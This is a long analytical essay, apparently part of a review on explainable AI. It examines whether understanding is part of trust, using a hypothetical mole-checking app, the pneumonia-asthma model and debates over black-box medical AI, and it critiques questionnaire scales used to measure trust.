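Defenders of the design-feature view can accept all this and still count explanations as design features. An explanation is a property of the system, and its understandability is a relation between the explanation and a user. Similarly, the height of a stair is a property of the staircase, and how easy it is to climb depends on the climber's legs, but architects can still make stairs easier for most people to climb. Schlicker and colleagues treat even actual trustworthiness as relative to the user, so it is not unusual for a relation to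 influence trust without being part of it.

This reply makes it harder for researchers to interpret a null result. If a patch has no effect on trust among 200 students, the students may have understood it and found it unimportant, or they may not have understood it. The makers have to test whether the people who will use the app understand the patch, instead of just declaring it understandable, and they may need different versions for dermatologists and hikers.

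A harder version of the objection is that trust also affects what people understand. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) points out that the way information is displayed affects trust, and that existing trust affects which information people select and how they interpret it. A user who already trusts the mole app may never ask for an explanation, so low understanding could be a result of high trust. Researchers can partly address this problem by randomly assigning who sees explanations, which lets them estimate the average effect of adding explanations on trust. They still can't isolate the effect of understanding this way, because they cannot randomly assign understanding, and people who understand an explanation may differ from those who don't in expertise, patience or trust.

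### Trust in the explanation and trust in the model

The other objection is that many XAI methods are post hoc, meaning that a separate program produces the explanation after the AI model has produced its output. Suppose the mole app's neural network gives a photograph a melanoma score of 0.80. The explanation program covers one region of the photograph at a time with a grey square and runs the network again. Covering the left border lowers the score to 0.35, while covering any other region leaves it above 0.70, so the program colours the left border. But the network's training photographs may not have included moles with grey squares on them, and the square itself may have caused part of the drop. LIME has a similar problem because it hides various combinations of regions and fits a simple formula to the results.

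The explanation is then a second output, which can have its own faults. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what influenced the model. The label and the patch can each be right or wrong, and a user who accepts the patch without question may respond as follows.

| Label | What influenced the network | Where the patch is | What the user may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The border | On the border | Accept a right label |
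| Right | The border | On a stray hair | Reject a right label |
| Wrong | A stray hair | On the stray hair | Reject a wrong label |
| Wrong | A stray hair | On the border | Accept a wrong label |

In the second and fourth rows, the explanation program misleads the user about the network. After several cases like the second, the user's trust in the app may fall even though its labels are good. A single question about trust in "the app" would not show whether the user had lost trust in the labels, the patches or both. Users also can't easily notice the fault, because they see the patch but not what influenced the network.

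One reply is that the objection does not apply to every explanation. If an app labels a mole suspicious whenever it is asymmetrical and more than six millimetres wide, the rule is both the method and the explanation, so there is no second program that could misdescribe it. Schlicker and colleagues count such simple rules among the cues that XAI research can provide, and suggest that complex models may be especially difficult to judge accurately. Simple models are often less accurate, however, so an app with a faithful explanation might miss more melanomas.

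For post-hoc explanations, the better reply is to accept that the explanation program is separate from the network. The makers can still add, replace or remove the program, so it remains part of the design, but it has its own trustworthiness. Mayer and colleagues' question "trust them to do what?" applies here, since labelling a mole and reporting the reason for the label are different tasks. A dermatologist might ignore the network's label but rely on the explanation program's patch to decide which part of a large mole to sample.

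Schlicker and colleagues make a comparable point about what they call secondary cues, which come from other people's assessments of a system, such as a certificate or a colleague's recommendation. Anyone who uses such a cue needs to judge its provider as well as the system. Users have the same reason to ask how good the source of a post-hoc explanation is, even though that source is software.

Faithfulness alone does not make an explanation useful for judging a label. In the earlier example, the patch fell on the mole for 76 of 80 correct labels and 18 of 20 wrong ones. Even if it described the network perfectly, a user who saw it on the mole could be only 81 per cent sure that the label was correct. A patch that misdescribed the network could still be a useful warning if it tended to land on bare skin when the label was wrong. The makers could discover such a pattern by comparing patches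 with biopsy results, and users could then heed the warning without believing that the patch showed how the network works.

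## Whether trust is justified without understanding

Users of the mole app can have good reason to doubt a label without knowing anything about the app's network. Researchers disagree about whether trust can also be justified without understanding. Some think people must understand how a system reaches its outputs, while others think evidence of its reliability is enough. Ratings of trust cannot settle this disagreement, because people can trust a system without good reason.

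### Warranted trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) describes trust in an AI system as trust that it will keep a contract, meaning something specific that people expect of it, such as labelling moles correctly or keeping photographs private. The system is trustworthy for that contract if it can keep it. A user's trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes that trust, so that in principle a change in what the system can do would change the trust.

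Suppose two users rate their trust in a good melanoma-detection app at 6 out of 7. One has read the results of a careful test, and the other likes the app's polished design. The design is a rough sign of quality, because makers with large budgets tend to produce both good designs and good models, but it would look the same if the model were bad. If an update made the app miss half of all melanomas, a new test would lower the first user's trust, while the second user's would stay at 6. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, regard warranted trust as akin to calibrated trust, but in this example both users' trust is equally well calibrated before any update, and only the first user's is warranted.

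Jacovi and colleagues derive a test from their definition. Researchers measure trust, make the system better or worse, and measure trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. The direction presumably matters too, since trust that rose as the system got worse would not be warranted. Users can pass this test without understanding the system, because trust can be warranted in two ways and only one involves understanding.

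### The case for understanding

Intrinsic trust comes from the system's reasoning. Jacovi and colleagues set two conditions: the user must understand how the system actually reasons, and that reasoning must match the user's prior ideas of how it should. A mole app user meets both if she learns that the network responds to uneven borders and already knows that such borders can indicate melanoma. A user who accepts an explanation that misdescribes the network fails the first condition. Someone who can follow every step of a short checklist but doesn't know what a melanoma looks like fails the second, so even a very simple system may not give a layperson intrinsic trust.

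The second condition depends on how accurate the user's ideas are. A user who wrongly believes that flat moles are never dangerous might approve of an app that ignores them. Jacovi and colleagues count a prior idea as relevant only if it helps the system keep its contract. That rule excludes this belief, but the user has no way to tell.

In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) argue that explanations foster trust if and only if they foster a strict kind, which they call paradigmatic trust, that is both justified and warranted. A summary of the paper by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes paradigmatic trust as believing that a system is trustworthy and relying on it without monitoring. For example, explanations of a diagnostic program would have to give a doctor a justified belief that the program is trustworthy, and the doctor would have to stop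 checking its work partly because of that belief.

A user who inspects the patch on every photograph is arguably still monitoring the mole app, even if the patch is useful. A user who studies the patches for a month, finds them sensible and then stops checking them would come closer to meeting the condition. Ferrario and Loi consider their account compatible with justifications from outside the system, and they do not claim that only explanations can justify trust.

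The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), arguing that important decisions call for models that people can understand directly. A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret. Rudin recommends interpretable models instead. Their makers restrict the form of these models so that people can follow them, for instance by using only a few factors.

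Rudin argues that a separate explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong, because an explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it. Even an accurate explanation can leave out what matters. In one of Rudin's examples, a heatmap shows which parts of a photograph a network used to assess whether it contained a Siberian husky, and the same photograph's heatmap for a transverse flute is almost identical. The mole app's patch might similarly look the same for "harmless" and "suspicious".

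Rudin argues that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, people cannot trust the explanations and therefore cannot trust the black box. The conclusion about the black box does not follow, because it can be right even when the explanation of it is wrong, and people may have other evidence that it is right. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate.

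Rudin also argues that interpretable models need not be less accurate. This is most convincing for data that come as meaningful quantities, such as age or number of arrests. COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again, needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. According to Rudin, three simple rules about age and past crimes predict equally well. COMPAS's longer form also leaves more room for mistakes. If each of 130 entries has a 1 per cent chance of a typing error, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one.

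Photographs are a harder case for interpretable models. Rudin accepts that deep networks have brought large gains in computer vision, but thinks researchers can build some interpretability into them without losing accuracy. In a 2026 paper, Savulescu, Babic and Cohen consider the possibility that interpretable models will not scale well enough and that separate explanations will not work either. In that case, anyone who insists on understanding would have to do without some useful systems.

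### The pneumonia model

The best-known argument for looking inside a model comes from a mid-1990s study of pneumonia patients. The study compared ways to predict which patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, recalls that neural networks were the most accurate method, but that the researchers judged them unsafe to use on patients and chose a simpler statistical model.

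They did so because another program in the comparison, which produced readable rules, had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was in the data because doctors considered pneumonia patients with asthma to be at very high risk and treated them aggressively, often sending them to intensive care, which lowered their risk. People with asthma also tended to seek help sooner.

A model can score well on tests despite this rule, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have asthma, and that 5 of them die despite intensive care, compared with 95 of the other 900. A model that associates asthma with lower risk is right about these patients and will also be right about test patients from the same hospitals. But if doctors used it to decide whom to send home, the asthma patients would lose their intensive care, and perhaps 20 in 100 would die. The test score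 would not change, because doctors had treated all the test patients without using the model.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues later returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), using models that add up a separate contribution from each factor, such as age or asthma. A doctor can inspect a contribution and remove it if it looks dangerous. Caruana's summary of a talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, reports that these models also associated chest pain and heart disease with lower risk, probably for similar reasons. Caruana believes the neural network had learned the same associations, but nobody noticed in the 1990s because the rule-learning program had not produced rules about them. If he is right, correcting the network only for asthma would have left at least two other dangerous patterns in place.

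Recognising the danger in the asthma rule took medical knowledge as well as a readable model, which fits Jacovi and colleagues' two conditions for intrinsic trust. Someone who could read the rule but did not know how hospitals treat asthma patients might have accepted it as a surprising discovery, so the example does not show that understandability alone makes a model safe.

### The case for evidence of reliability

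Extrinsic trust comes from a system's behaviour, as when a patient trusts a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses. Jacovi and colleagues describe it as essentially trust in the evaluation. It is warranted only if both the system and the evaluation are trustworthy. The test cases must have correct labels and resemble the cases that users will bring, conditions must not change much after testing, and the score must measure what users care about. The pneumonia networks would fail the last requirement, since their scores measured how well they predicted deaths under existing treatment, but doctors wanted to know who could safely go home.

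In *Grounds for trust*, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) defend this kind of trust for computer simulations, which take far more steps than any person could check. Their position, computational reliabilism, adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Goldman uses the example of an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is just luck. In the same way, scientists are justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation produces trustworthy results most of the time.

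They then need grounds for thinking that it does, and Durán and Formanek offer four. One is verification and validation, which involve checking that the program correctly solves its mathematical model and comparing the results with measurements, respectively. Another is robustness analysis, in which researchers see whether differently built models agree. For example, two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when cases would peak, although one put the share of people infected 5 to 10 per cent higher. The other two grounds are the methods' record of successes and failures, and expert knowledge.

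Goldman's theory requires a process to be reliable but does not require people to show that it is. Durán and Formanek do require scientists to give reasons for relying on each of their four grounds. This makes their position more useful in practice, but each reason then needs its own justification, and they admit they cannot say where this chain ends.

Computational reliabilism therefore requires more than high accuracy. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It classified about 95 per cent of the photographs correctly, but Durán calls it unreliable because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and nobody has grounds to infer it from facial features alone. Durán thus counts scientific practice and debate, as well as technical performance, among the signs of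 reliability.

This verdict is sensible, but it brings the two views closer together. Critics can reject the classifier without knowing how its network combines the features, but they must know that it uses only faces, which is information about process in Lee and See's sense. Durán's reliabilism therefore requires some idea of what the model is doing, even though it doesn't require looking inside it.

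Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medicine. They imagine a program that calculates doses of chemotherapy, and argue that its reliability justifies medical staff in believing that a dose is right. They argue that an explanation would not give staff a better reason, since a second program has to produce it and staff would need a reason to believe that program too. This is a fair objection to post-hoc explanations, but not to Rudin's interpretable models. Durán and Jongsma also weaken their position when they later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable.

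They separate believing a result from acting on it. Suppose a reliable program warns that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups can believe the program and still disagree about what to do. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear.

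The philosopher Alex London defends black boxes in medicine by pointing out how much of medicine is already opaque. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. In both cases they had evidence that the drug helped. Plausible theories about why a treatment should work, on the other hand, have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed this was false. London concludes that careful testing matters more than explanation where knowledge of causes is incomplete, and he calls it a "lethal prejudice" to always prefer simpler models to more accurate ones.

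This comparison is a good argument against the view that trust without understanding is always irrational. But it supports trusting AI systems only to the extent that their tests resemble drug trials, in which researchers give patients the treatment and see what happens to them. A mole app that has classified stored photographs correctly has not passed such a test. London accepts this and calls for trials that compare medical AI with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients.

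Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, defend interpretability against the charge of prejudice. In an earlier version of the paper, they point out that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate black boxes. This preference matters even if it is mistaken, because a more accurate system will not help patients if doctors ignore it.

London also reads the pneumonia example differently. Asthma patients did have a lower risk of death under standard care, so the model was right about the risk its data measured. The mistake would have been to use it for another decision without testing it first. London is right about where the error lay, but a trial would have revealed it only after some asthma patients had gone home and died. The researchers saw the danger before they tried the model on anyone because they could read the rule.

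### When explanation is out of reach

Lee and See's account of trust assumes that people often lack a full understanding of automation. They write that trust guides reliance when automation is too complex for complete understanding to be practical, and that it replaces supervision when people cannot observe something directly. An operator who could check every step of a controller's work would hardly need to trust it. This describes what trust is for, but misplaced trust can serve the same purpose. The account also leaves room for partial understanding, such as knowing that the mole app does badly in dim light.

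In *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*, Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) argue that explanation can fail even between honest, rational people who want it to succeed. They model explanation as a search in which the explainer looks through the concepts they know for one the listener also knows, then builds a path from it to the new idea. A doctor might understand a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, if an engineer compared it to seeking several second opinions, but the engineer may not think of that comparison during a short consultation.

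In the simplest version of the model, every concept connects to every other and the explainer tries them one at a time. If the explainer knows *N* concepts, including the one to be explained, and the listener shares *K* of them, the expected number of attempts is *N* / (*K* + 1). With 100 concepts, that is 50 attempts if they share one, 20 if they share four, and 5 if they share 19. Each attempt takes effort, and each failure suggests that the two share less than they hoped, so it can be rational to give up before finding a connection that exists. The listener must then either trust the explainer or do without the information.

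Truong and colleagues show that people may have to choose between trusting a system and rejecting it. Their model gives no basis for choosing, since a listener can fail to understand a good system and a bad one for the same reason. They call trust an inferior substitute for explanation, because people who have not connected new knowledge to what they already know cannot adapt it or pass it on. They also warn that plausible but spurious explanations can lead people to trust language models, and that people may then ask for fewer explanations.

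### Changed conditions, single cases and experts

A system's good record is evidence that it works under the conditions in which it was used. Durán discusses Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' best diagnosis. The local clinicians may not always have been right, but a Danish hospital could not rely on the American record alone.

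Supporters of understanding can say that knowing how a system works helps people anticipate such failures, as in the example of the mole app and the yellow lamp. Reliabilists can reply that nobody foresees every relevant change, so hospitals should test a system again wherever they introduce it. Durán also defines reliability as a tendency to produce correct results over an appropriate range of cases, which is more than a count of past successes. It is difficult to know which cases belong in that range, but someone who knows what a system responds to can better judge which new conditions to test.

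Average accuracy can also be misleading about a single case. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right half the time, but more often for some groups than for others. Suppose the mole app labels 45 of 50 raised moles correctly and only 5 of 50 flat ones. An explanation that reveals this pattern lets users trust the app on raised moles, even though its overall accuracy is 50 per cent. But the makers could help users in the same way by publishing separate results for raised and flat moles, without explaining the network.

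Separate results are less helpful when a person has information that the system lacks. Rudin notes that COMPAS omits the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to account for this themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know it. A patient whose mother had melanoma faces a similar problem with the mole app. If the app uses only the photograph, the patient should worry more than the label suggests, but if it already uses family history, worrying more would count the same risk twice. To avoid either mistake, the patient has to know what information the app uses, though not how the network processes it.

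*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) objects more radically to averages, arguing that even one error may be too many in important decisions. But interpretable models and doctors also make errors. If people could rely only on sources that are never wrong, the mole app's user could not consult a dermatologist either. The severity of an error is a good reason to demand a better record from any source, and perhaps a second check.

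The dispute also looks less stark if one person can understand a system on another's behalf. Pneumonia patients did not need to read the asthma rule, because researchers read it for them. Jacovi and colleagues count the opinion of an expert who has examined a system as one source of extrinsic trust. If trusting a system means being vulnerable to its mistakes, the expert may understand it without trusting it. The patient trusts the system without understanding it and so has to judge the expert, which is a matter of trust between people.

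Durán and Jongsma likewise want doctors to stay involved in decisions and to know a system's limitations, but they do not expect doctors to understand its inner workings. Doctors already use MRI scanners this way. In a 2025 review of the debate, Blackman and a co-author find a compelling case against black boxes that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. This division of labour is reasonable for hospitals, but it is less helpful to someone using a phone app alone, who may have no expert to ask and may never learn whether an expert has examined the app.

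### What each view asks of a study of trust

If justified trust requires understanding, researchers evaluating trust must test whether users know how the system works, rather than rely on users' ratings of their own understanding. They must also ask whether users have good grounds for finding the system's reasoning acceptable. High trust among users who fail either test would be a warning sign, even if the system happened to be accurate.

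If evidence of reliability is enough to justify trust, a user could be fully justified in trusting a system with no understanding of how it works. A researcher would instead ask what users know about the system's record, whether the tests it is based on suit their situation, and whether any expert they rely on is competent. Interpreting this evidence takes some skill, and a few personal experiences can rarely replace the evidence.

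On either view, trust requires that users have something to lose. Jacovi and colleagues examined seven collections of tasks that researchers use to study explanations of language programs, and found only two or three laborious and risky enough for trust to be a meaningful question. Both views concern the grounds for trust, so neither makes understanding a part of trust itself.

Researchers could compare the two kinds of grounds for trust by changing how a system reasons while keeping its test score the same. For example, two versions of the mole app might do equally well on a hospital's photographs, though one responds to uneven borders and the other to ink marks that doctors have drawn beside suspicious moles. Users who correctly understand faithful explanations should trust the second version less. Users who rely on the score will trust both equally until someone tests the apps on photographs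 taken at home, which have no ink marks.

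## Whether questionnaires can tell understanding from trust

That comparison would require measuring trust and understanding separately. Most researchers measure trust with questionnaires. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89 per cent of publications on trust in AI use them. Questionnaires can also measure understanding, but only self-rated understanding. Whether a questionnaire can distinguish trust from understanding depends partly on how people answer it and partly on what researchers mean by trust.

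### How researchers tell two scales apart

Suppose 300 users of the mole app rate six statements from 1 to 5. Three are about trust, such as "I can rely on the app", and three are about understanding, such as "I know why the app gave this label". If the two sets measure different things, people who agree with one trust statement will usually agree with the other two, but will be much less likely to agree with the statements about understanding. The correlations might be about 0.7 within each set and 0.3 between the sets, where 0 means that two answers are unrelated and 1 means that they rise and fall together perfectly. If all the correlations were 0.7, nobody could tell from the answers that the statements covered two topics.

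Factor analysis finds such groups among many statements. It is based on the assumption that answers correlate because they reflect a smaller number of unobserved quantities, called factors. A statement's loading is the estimated strength of its tie to a factor. In an exploratory analysis, researchers use a program to find the groups. In a confirmatory analysis, they specify the groups beforehand and check how well those groups reproduce the correlations in the data.

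Two scales can form separate factors and still overlap so much that there is little point in reporting both. Tests of discriminant validity check for this. A common one, the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, divides the typical correlation between the two sets of statements by the typical correlation within them. In the mole app example, it is 0.3 divided by 0.7, or 0.43. A ratio near 1 would mean that statements from different scales correlate as strongly as statements from the same scale. Cautious researchers want a ratio below 0.85.

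*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) applied these tests to a survey of 342 AI users in South Korea. Each respondent thought of one AI system they had used and rated three statements on each of eight topics, including their understanding of the system and their trust in it. Understanding and trust correlated at 0.58, and the ratio was 0.64. Each statement was also more strongly related to its own scale than to any other. Respondents therefore distinguished between understanding a system and trusting it.

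Trust overlapped more with perceived accuracy (ratio 0.73), which is how consistently users think the system gives correct outputs. This fits the ordinary meaning of trust, which has much more to do with expecting a system to be right than with understanding it.

### Why separate factors do not settle the dispute

Marks in algebra and geometry may form separate factors, although both are part of mathematical ability. Hours of homework would probably form a third factor, but homework is a cause of mathematical ability and not a part of it. Factor analysis can show that the three differ, but people have to use the meaning of "mathematical ability" to decide which of them are part of it.

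Rehman's survey illustrates the problem. Rehman assumed that understanding and perceived accuracy both influence trust, and estimated a path coefficient for each. The coefficient for understanding was 0.39, meaning that among people who rated the system's accuracy equally, those who scored one standard deviation higher on understanding scored on average 0.39 standard deviations higher on trust. The coefficient for perceived accuracy was 0.49, and together the two accounted for 54 per cent of the variation in trust.

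The same answers also fit the view that understanding is part of trust. If understanding, perceived accuracy and the statements Rehman called trust all reflect a broader kind of trust, the correlation between any two of them should be the product of their loadings on it. Loadings of 0.596 for understanding, 0.660 for accuracy and 0.977 for the trust statements give the correlations Rehman found, which are 0.582 between understanding and the trust statements, 0.645 between accuracy and the trust statements, and 0.393 between understanding and accuracy. Rehman's coefficients reproduce the same three correlations, so the data give no reason to prefer either model.

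Trust might also come before perceived understanding. If trust made people feel that they understood a system and that it was accurate, and these two feelings had no other connection, they would correlate at 0.582 × 0.645 = 0.375. Rehman found 0.393, and in a sample of 342 a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Rehman accepts that trusting a system may lead users to feel that they understand it.

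An experiment that gave some users better explanations could show whether understanding or trust comes first, but not whether understanding is part of trust. If the explanations raised only users' ratings of their understanding, those who count understanding as part of trust would say that trust had risen, and those who don't would disagree. Scharowski and colleagues, discussing their own factor analysis, say that the structure of a psychological concept ultimately rests on theory, not statistics.

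Other limits of Rehman's survey could affect the size of the link. Participants answered all the questions in one sitting, and none of the statements was worded negatively, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read would have raised every correlation. Rehman tested for this bias and found little sign of it, but does not rule it out. Participants also chose their own systems, and Rehman did not record which. If the accurate systems were also the simple ones, understanding and trust would be correlated across users even if neither affected the other. Rehman wrote the statements for this survey and did not pilot them, and participants answered in English, which was not everyone's first language.

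The survey also gives reason for caution about self-ratings in general. People who trusted their system more were more likely to say that their trust matched its performance, with a correlation of 0.63. They may have watched the system carefully, or they may have trusted it too much and felt sure of themselves. Rehman could not tell these groups apart without knowing how well the systems worked.

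### Körber's questionnaire

Moritz Körber based his 2019 Trust in Automation questionnaire on a theory about where understanding belongs. He wrote 57 statements and reduced them to 19, which form six scales. *Trust in Automation (TiA)*, an entry in the HRI Scale Database, an online collection of questionnaires about robots and automation, notes that two of the 19 were added after the analysis. The experts who reviewed the questionnaire for the database found no follow-up test of its factor structure and credited it with 8 of the 13 steps they look for in developing a scale. The six scales are therefore a reasonable proposal based on a first analysis, and other researchers still need to confirm them.

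Körber defines trust almost exactly as Mayer and colleagues do, as willingness to be vulnerable, and likewise treats judgements about the other party as grounds for trust. Three of the scales cover these judgements. Reliability/Competence corresponds to Lee and See's performance, Understandability/Predictability to process, and Intention of Developers to purpose. Familiarity covers users' experience of similar systems, and Propensity to Trust covers their general attitude to automation. The remaining scale measures trust itself with only two statements, "I trust the system" and "I can rely on the system."

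Understandability is thus an antecedent in this model because a judgement about a system comes before the willingness to depend on it.

The Understandability/Predictability scale has four statements. Users rate whether the system's state was clear and whether they could understand why things happened. They also rate whether the system reacts unpredictably and whether its next action is hard to identify, and agreeing with either of these lowers the score. These last two statements are about prediction, so an app that labelled every mole harmless would score well on them.

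Researchers who use the questionnaire often add all 19 answers into one score and call it trust. Understandability then counts twice as much as trust itself, because it has four statements and trust has only two, and the total can rise even when trust falls.

Researchers can easily avoid this by reporting the scales separately, as the 2025 pilot study *Feasibility of a multimodal AI-based clinical assessment platform in emergency care* does. Its participants rated the platform's understandability and predictability at 4.12 out of 5, its reliability and competence at 3.62, and their trust in it at 3.92. A single average would have hidden the gap between the first two ratings.

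### What the egg cooker's total score contained

Chakraborty and colleagues used Körber's questionnaire in their egg cooker study and published scores for all six scales as well as the total. The last column of the table below shows each scale's contribution to the change in the total, which is the change in the scale's average multiplied by its number of statements.

| Scale | Statements | Without explanations | With explanations | Points added to the total |
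|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability/Competence | 6 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| Understandability/Predictability | 4 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0 |
| Familiarity | 2 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Intention of Developers | 2 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 0 |
| Propensity to Trust | 3 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Trust in Automation | 2 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| Total score | 19 | 58.6 | 61.2 | 2.6 |

The contributions add up to 2.4 rather than 2.6 because the published averages are rounded. Only about a quarter of the rise in the total came from the statements about trust. Familiarity and Propensity to Trust each added as much as those statements did. Yet explanations can't give anyone past experience of similar systems, and a general attitude to automation should hardly change within 25 minutes. Participants' greater success in the second round may have lifted all these ratings.

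Understandability/Predictability stayed at 3.3, but ratings rose on the two separate statements about understanding. The average for "I was able to understand the AI recommendations for cooking the egg" rose from 3.38 to 3.92, and the average for a similar statement about how the egg cooking machine works rose from 3.12 to 3.70.

The difference probably comes from the content of the explanations. Participants learned from them which settings to leave alone and which to adjust, for example to keep the egg's initial temperature between 32 and 34 degrees. Someone who reads this knows what to do next, and may well say that the recommendation is understandable. But the explanation does not show how the AI chose that range or what it will recommend for the next egg, which is closer to what Körber's scale covers. "The system" in Körber's statements could also mean either the AI or the cooker. Two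 measures of self-rated understanding can therefore give different results for the same people, and a researcher who had used only one would have reported either a clear gain or none.

Trust and understandability scores also changed separately within the groups. Among the 71 people whose explanations took the form of rules, trust rose from 2.8 to 3.2 while understandability stayed at 3.2. This is some evidence that people can come to trust a system more without feeling that they understand it better, but it is weak because this group started with the lowest trust and so had the most room to improve.

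### The Chancey and Jian scales

Many other studies use either the Chancey scale or the Jian scale. Only the Chancey scale includes understanding, which it calls process-based trust. Chancey and colleagues adapted their scale from Madsen and Gregor's, and Jian, Bisantz and Drury published theirs in 2000.

McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) list all 12 statements of the Jian scale in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*. Seven are favourable, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am confident in the system", and five are unfavourable, such as "The system is deceptive". None is about how the system works or whether the user can understand it. The closest is "I am familiar with the system", but a person can be familiar with a system, such as a lift, without knowing how it works.

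Yamani and colleagues compared the two scales using ratings from 129 students who had each taken part in one of four experiments with a simple flight simulator. The students steered with a joystick while an automated alarm monitored the engine gauges. The alarm was usually right; in one experiment it was 70 per cent reliable. A confirmatory factor analysis supported three separate factors in the Chancey scale, for performance, process and purpose. The students' ratings of how well they understood the alarm therefore did not just repeat their ratings of how well it worked.

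Overall scores on the two scales were only weakly related. People who agreed with the favourable statements on the Jian scale gave somewhat higher ratings on all three parts of the Chancey scale, but agreement with the unfavourable statements predicted none of them. The choice of scale could also change a study's result. In one experiment, students who had three tasks trusted the alarm more than students who had two, according to the Jian scale, but the Chancey scale showed no such difference.

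Yamani and colleagues conclude that the two scales probably measure different things, which is a good reason not to combine studies that used different scales as if they had measured the same outcome. But this difference does not show which scale treats understanding correctly. Their statistical model assumed an overall factor, called trust, above performance, process and purpose, but separate judgements that influence trust could have produced similar answers.

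The experiments were also an odd setting for studying understanding, because the program generated the alarm's failures at random, with no cause for the students to discover. As Yamani and colleagues acknowledge, failures outside the laboratory have causes that operators can take into account when they decide whether to trust a system. Ratings of process might matter more, and relate differently to trust, where understanding a system helps people anticipate its mistakes.

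The Jian scale had a much larger test with AI in a 2025 study by Scharowski and colleagues. In it, 1,485 people in the United States each watched two short videos, one of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. The AI behaved well in one video and badly in the other. In the bad versions, the car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing, and the chatbot said that 50 is bigger than 5,000. On the seven favourable statements, the good chatbot scored 4.57 out of 7 and the bad one 2.00. On the five unfavourable statements, the good chatbot scored 2.31 and the bad one 4.81. The results for the car were similar.

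The scale's makers had treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one dimension because the two correlated at about -0.95 in their data. Scharowski and colleagues found a weaker connection. A model with a single factor fitted their data badly, while one with separate factors for trust and distrust met two of their three standards. The third, a measure of misfit that should be below 0.06, fell from 0.157 with one factor to 0.103 with two, which is still poor. They recommend reporting separate scores for trust and distrust and strongly advise against a single total.

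The same advice applies to Körber's questionnaire, for a similar reason. Someone who has never used the mole app may neither trust nor distrust it much, while someone whose melanoma it missed will trust it little and distrust it a lot. A single score could be low for both, though the first user needs information and the second needs a better app.

Scharowski and colleagues mention that wording could also explain their two factors. All the trust statements are positive and all the distrust statements are negative, and people sometimes respond to the wording as well as the content. They still think there are good theoretical reasons to separate trust from distrust. But in any questionnaire, including those with a scale for understanding, statements can form a group because they are worded alike.

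McGrath and colleagues also found two groups of statements when 270 people read short stories about a self-driving car, a virtual assistant or a medical app. They still averaged all 12 statements into a single score. Trust in the medical app was 4.66 when it had performed well in the story and 2.66 when it had performed badly, and the score predicted whether people intended to follow an app's advice even after allowing for which story they had read. A single score can therefore detect that people prefer a competent system, even if it is too crude to show why they distrust a bad one.

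The Jian scale has an advantage for research on explanations because it has no items about understanding, so a gain in understanding cannot directly raise the score. If scores rise after users see explanations, something other than their sense of understanding must have changed, although it could be their familiarity with the system. The disadvantage is that the scale does not show whether users understood the explanations, so a researcher who finds no change in trust needs another measure to interpret the result.

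### Measuring understanding inside or outside a trust scale

Newer questionnaires are divided in the same way. TrustSix measures transparency as part of trust. This may suit a company that wants a broad picture of how customers feel about a product, but not a researcher who wants to know whether transparency raises trust.

For research on explanations, Robert Hoffman and colleagues instead offer separate measures of trust, satisfaction with the explanations and users' mental models of the system. Their trust scale has eight statements taken from older scales, including Jian's. They published it without evidence of its validity, but in *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues tested it on the same 1,485 people who rated the videos and found that it performed well. In an earlier, smaller test, in which an AI valued houses, the scale fit the data well only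 after researchers removed some statements.

Even this scale does not completely separate trust from understanding. One of its statements is that the system's outputs are very predictable, and users may well think of predictability as a kind of understanding. The overlap is much smaller than in Körber's total score, but a researcher who expects explanations to make a system more predictable should check whether that statement alone accounts for a rise in the score.

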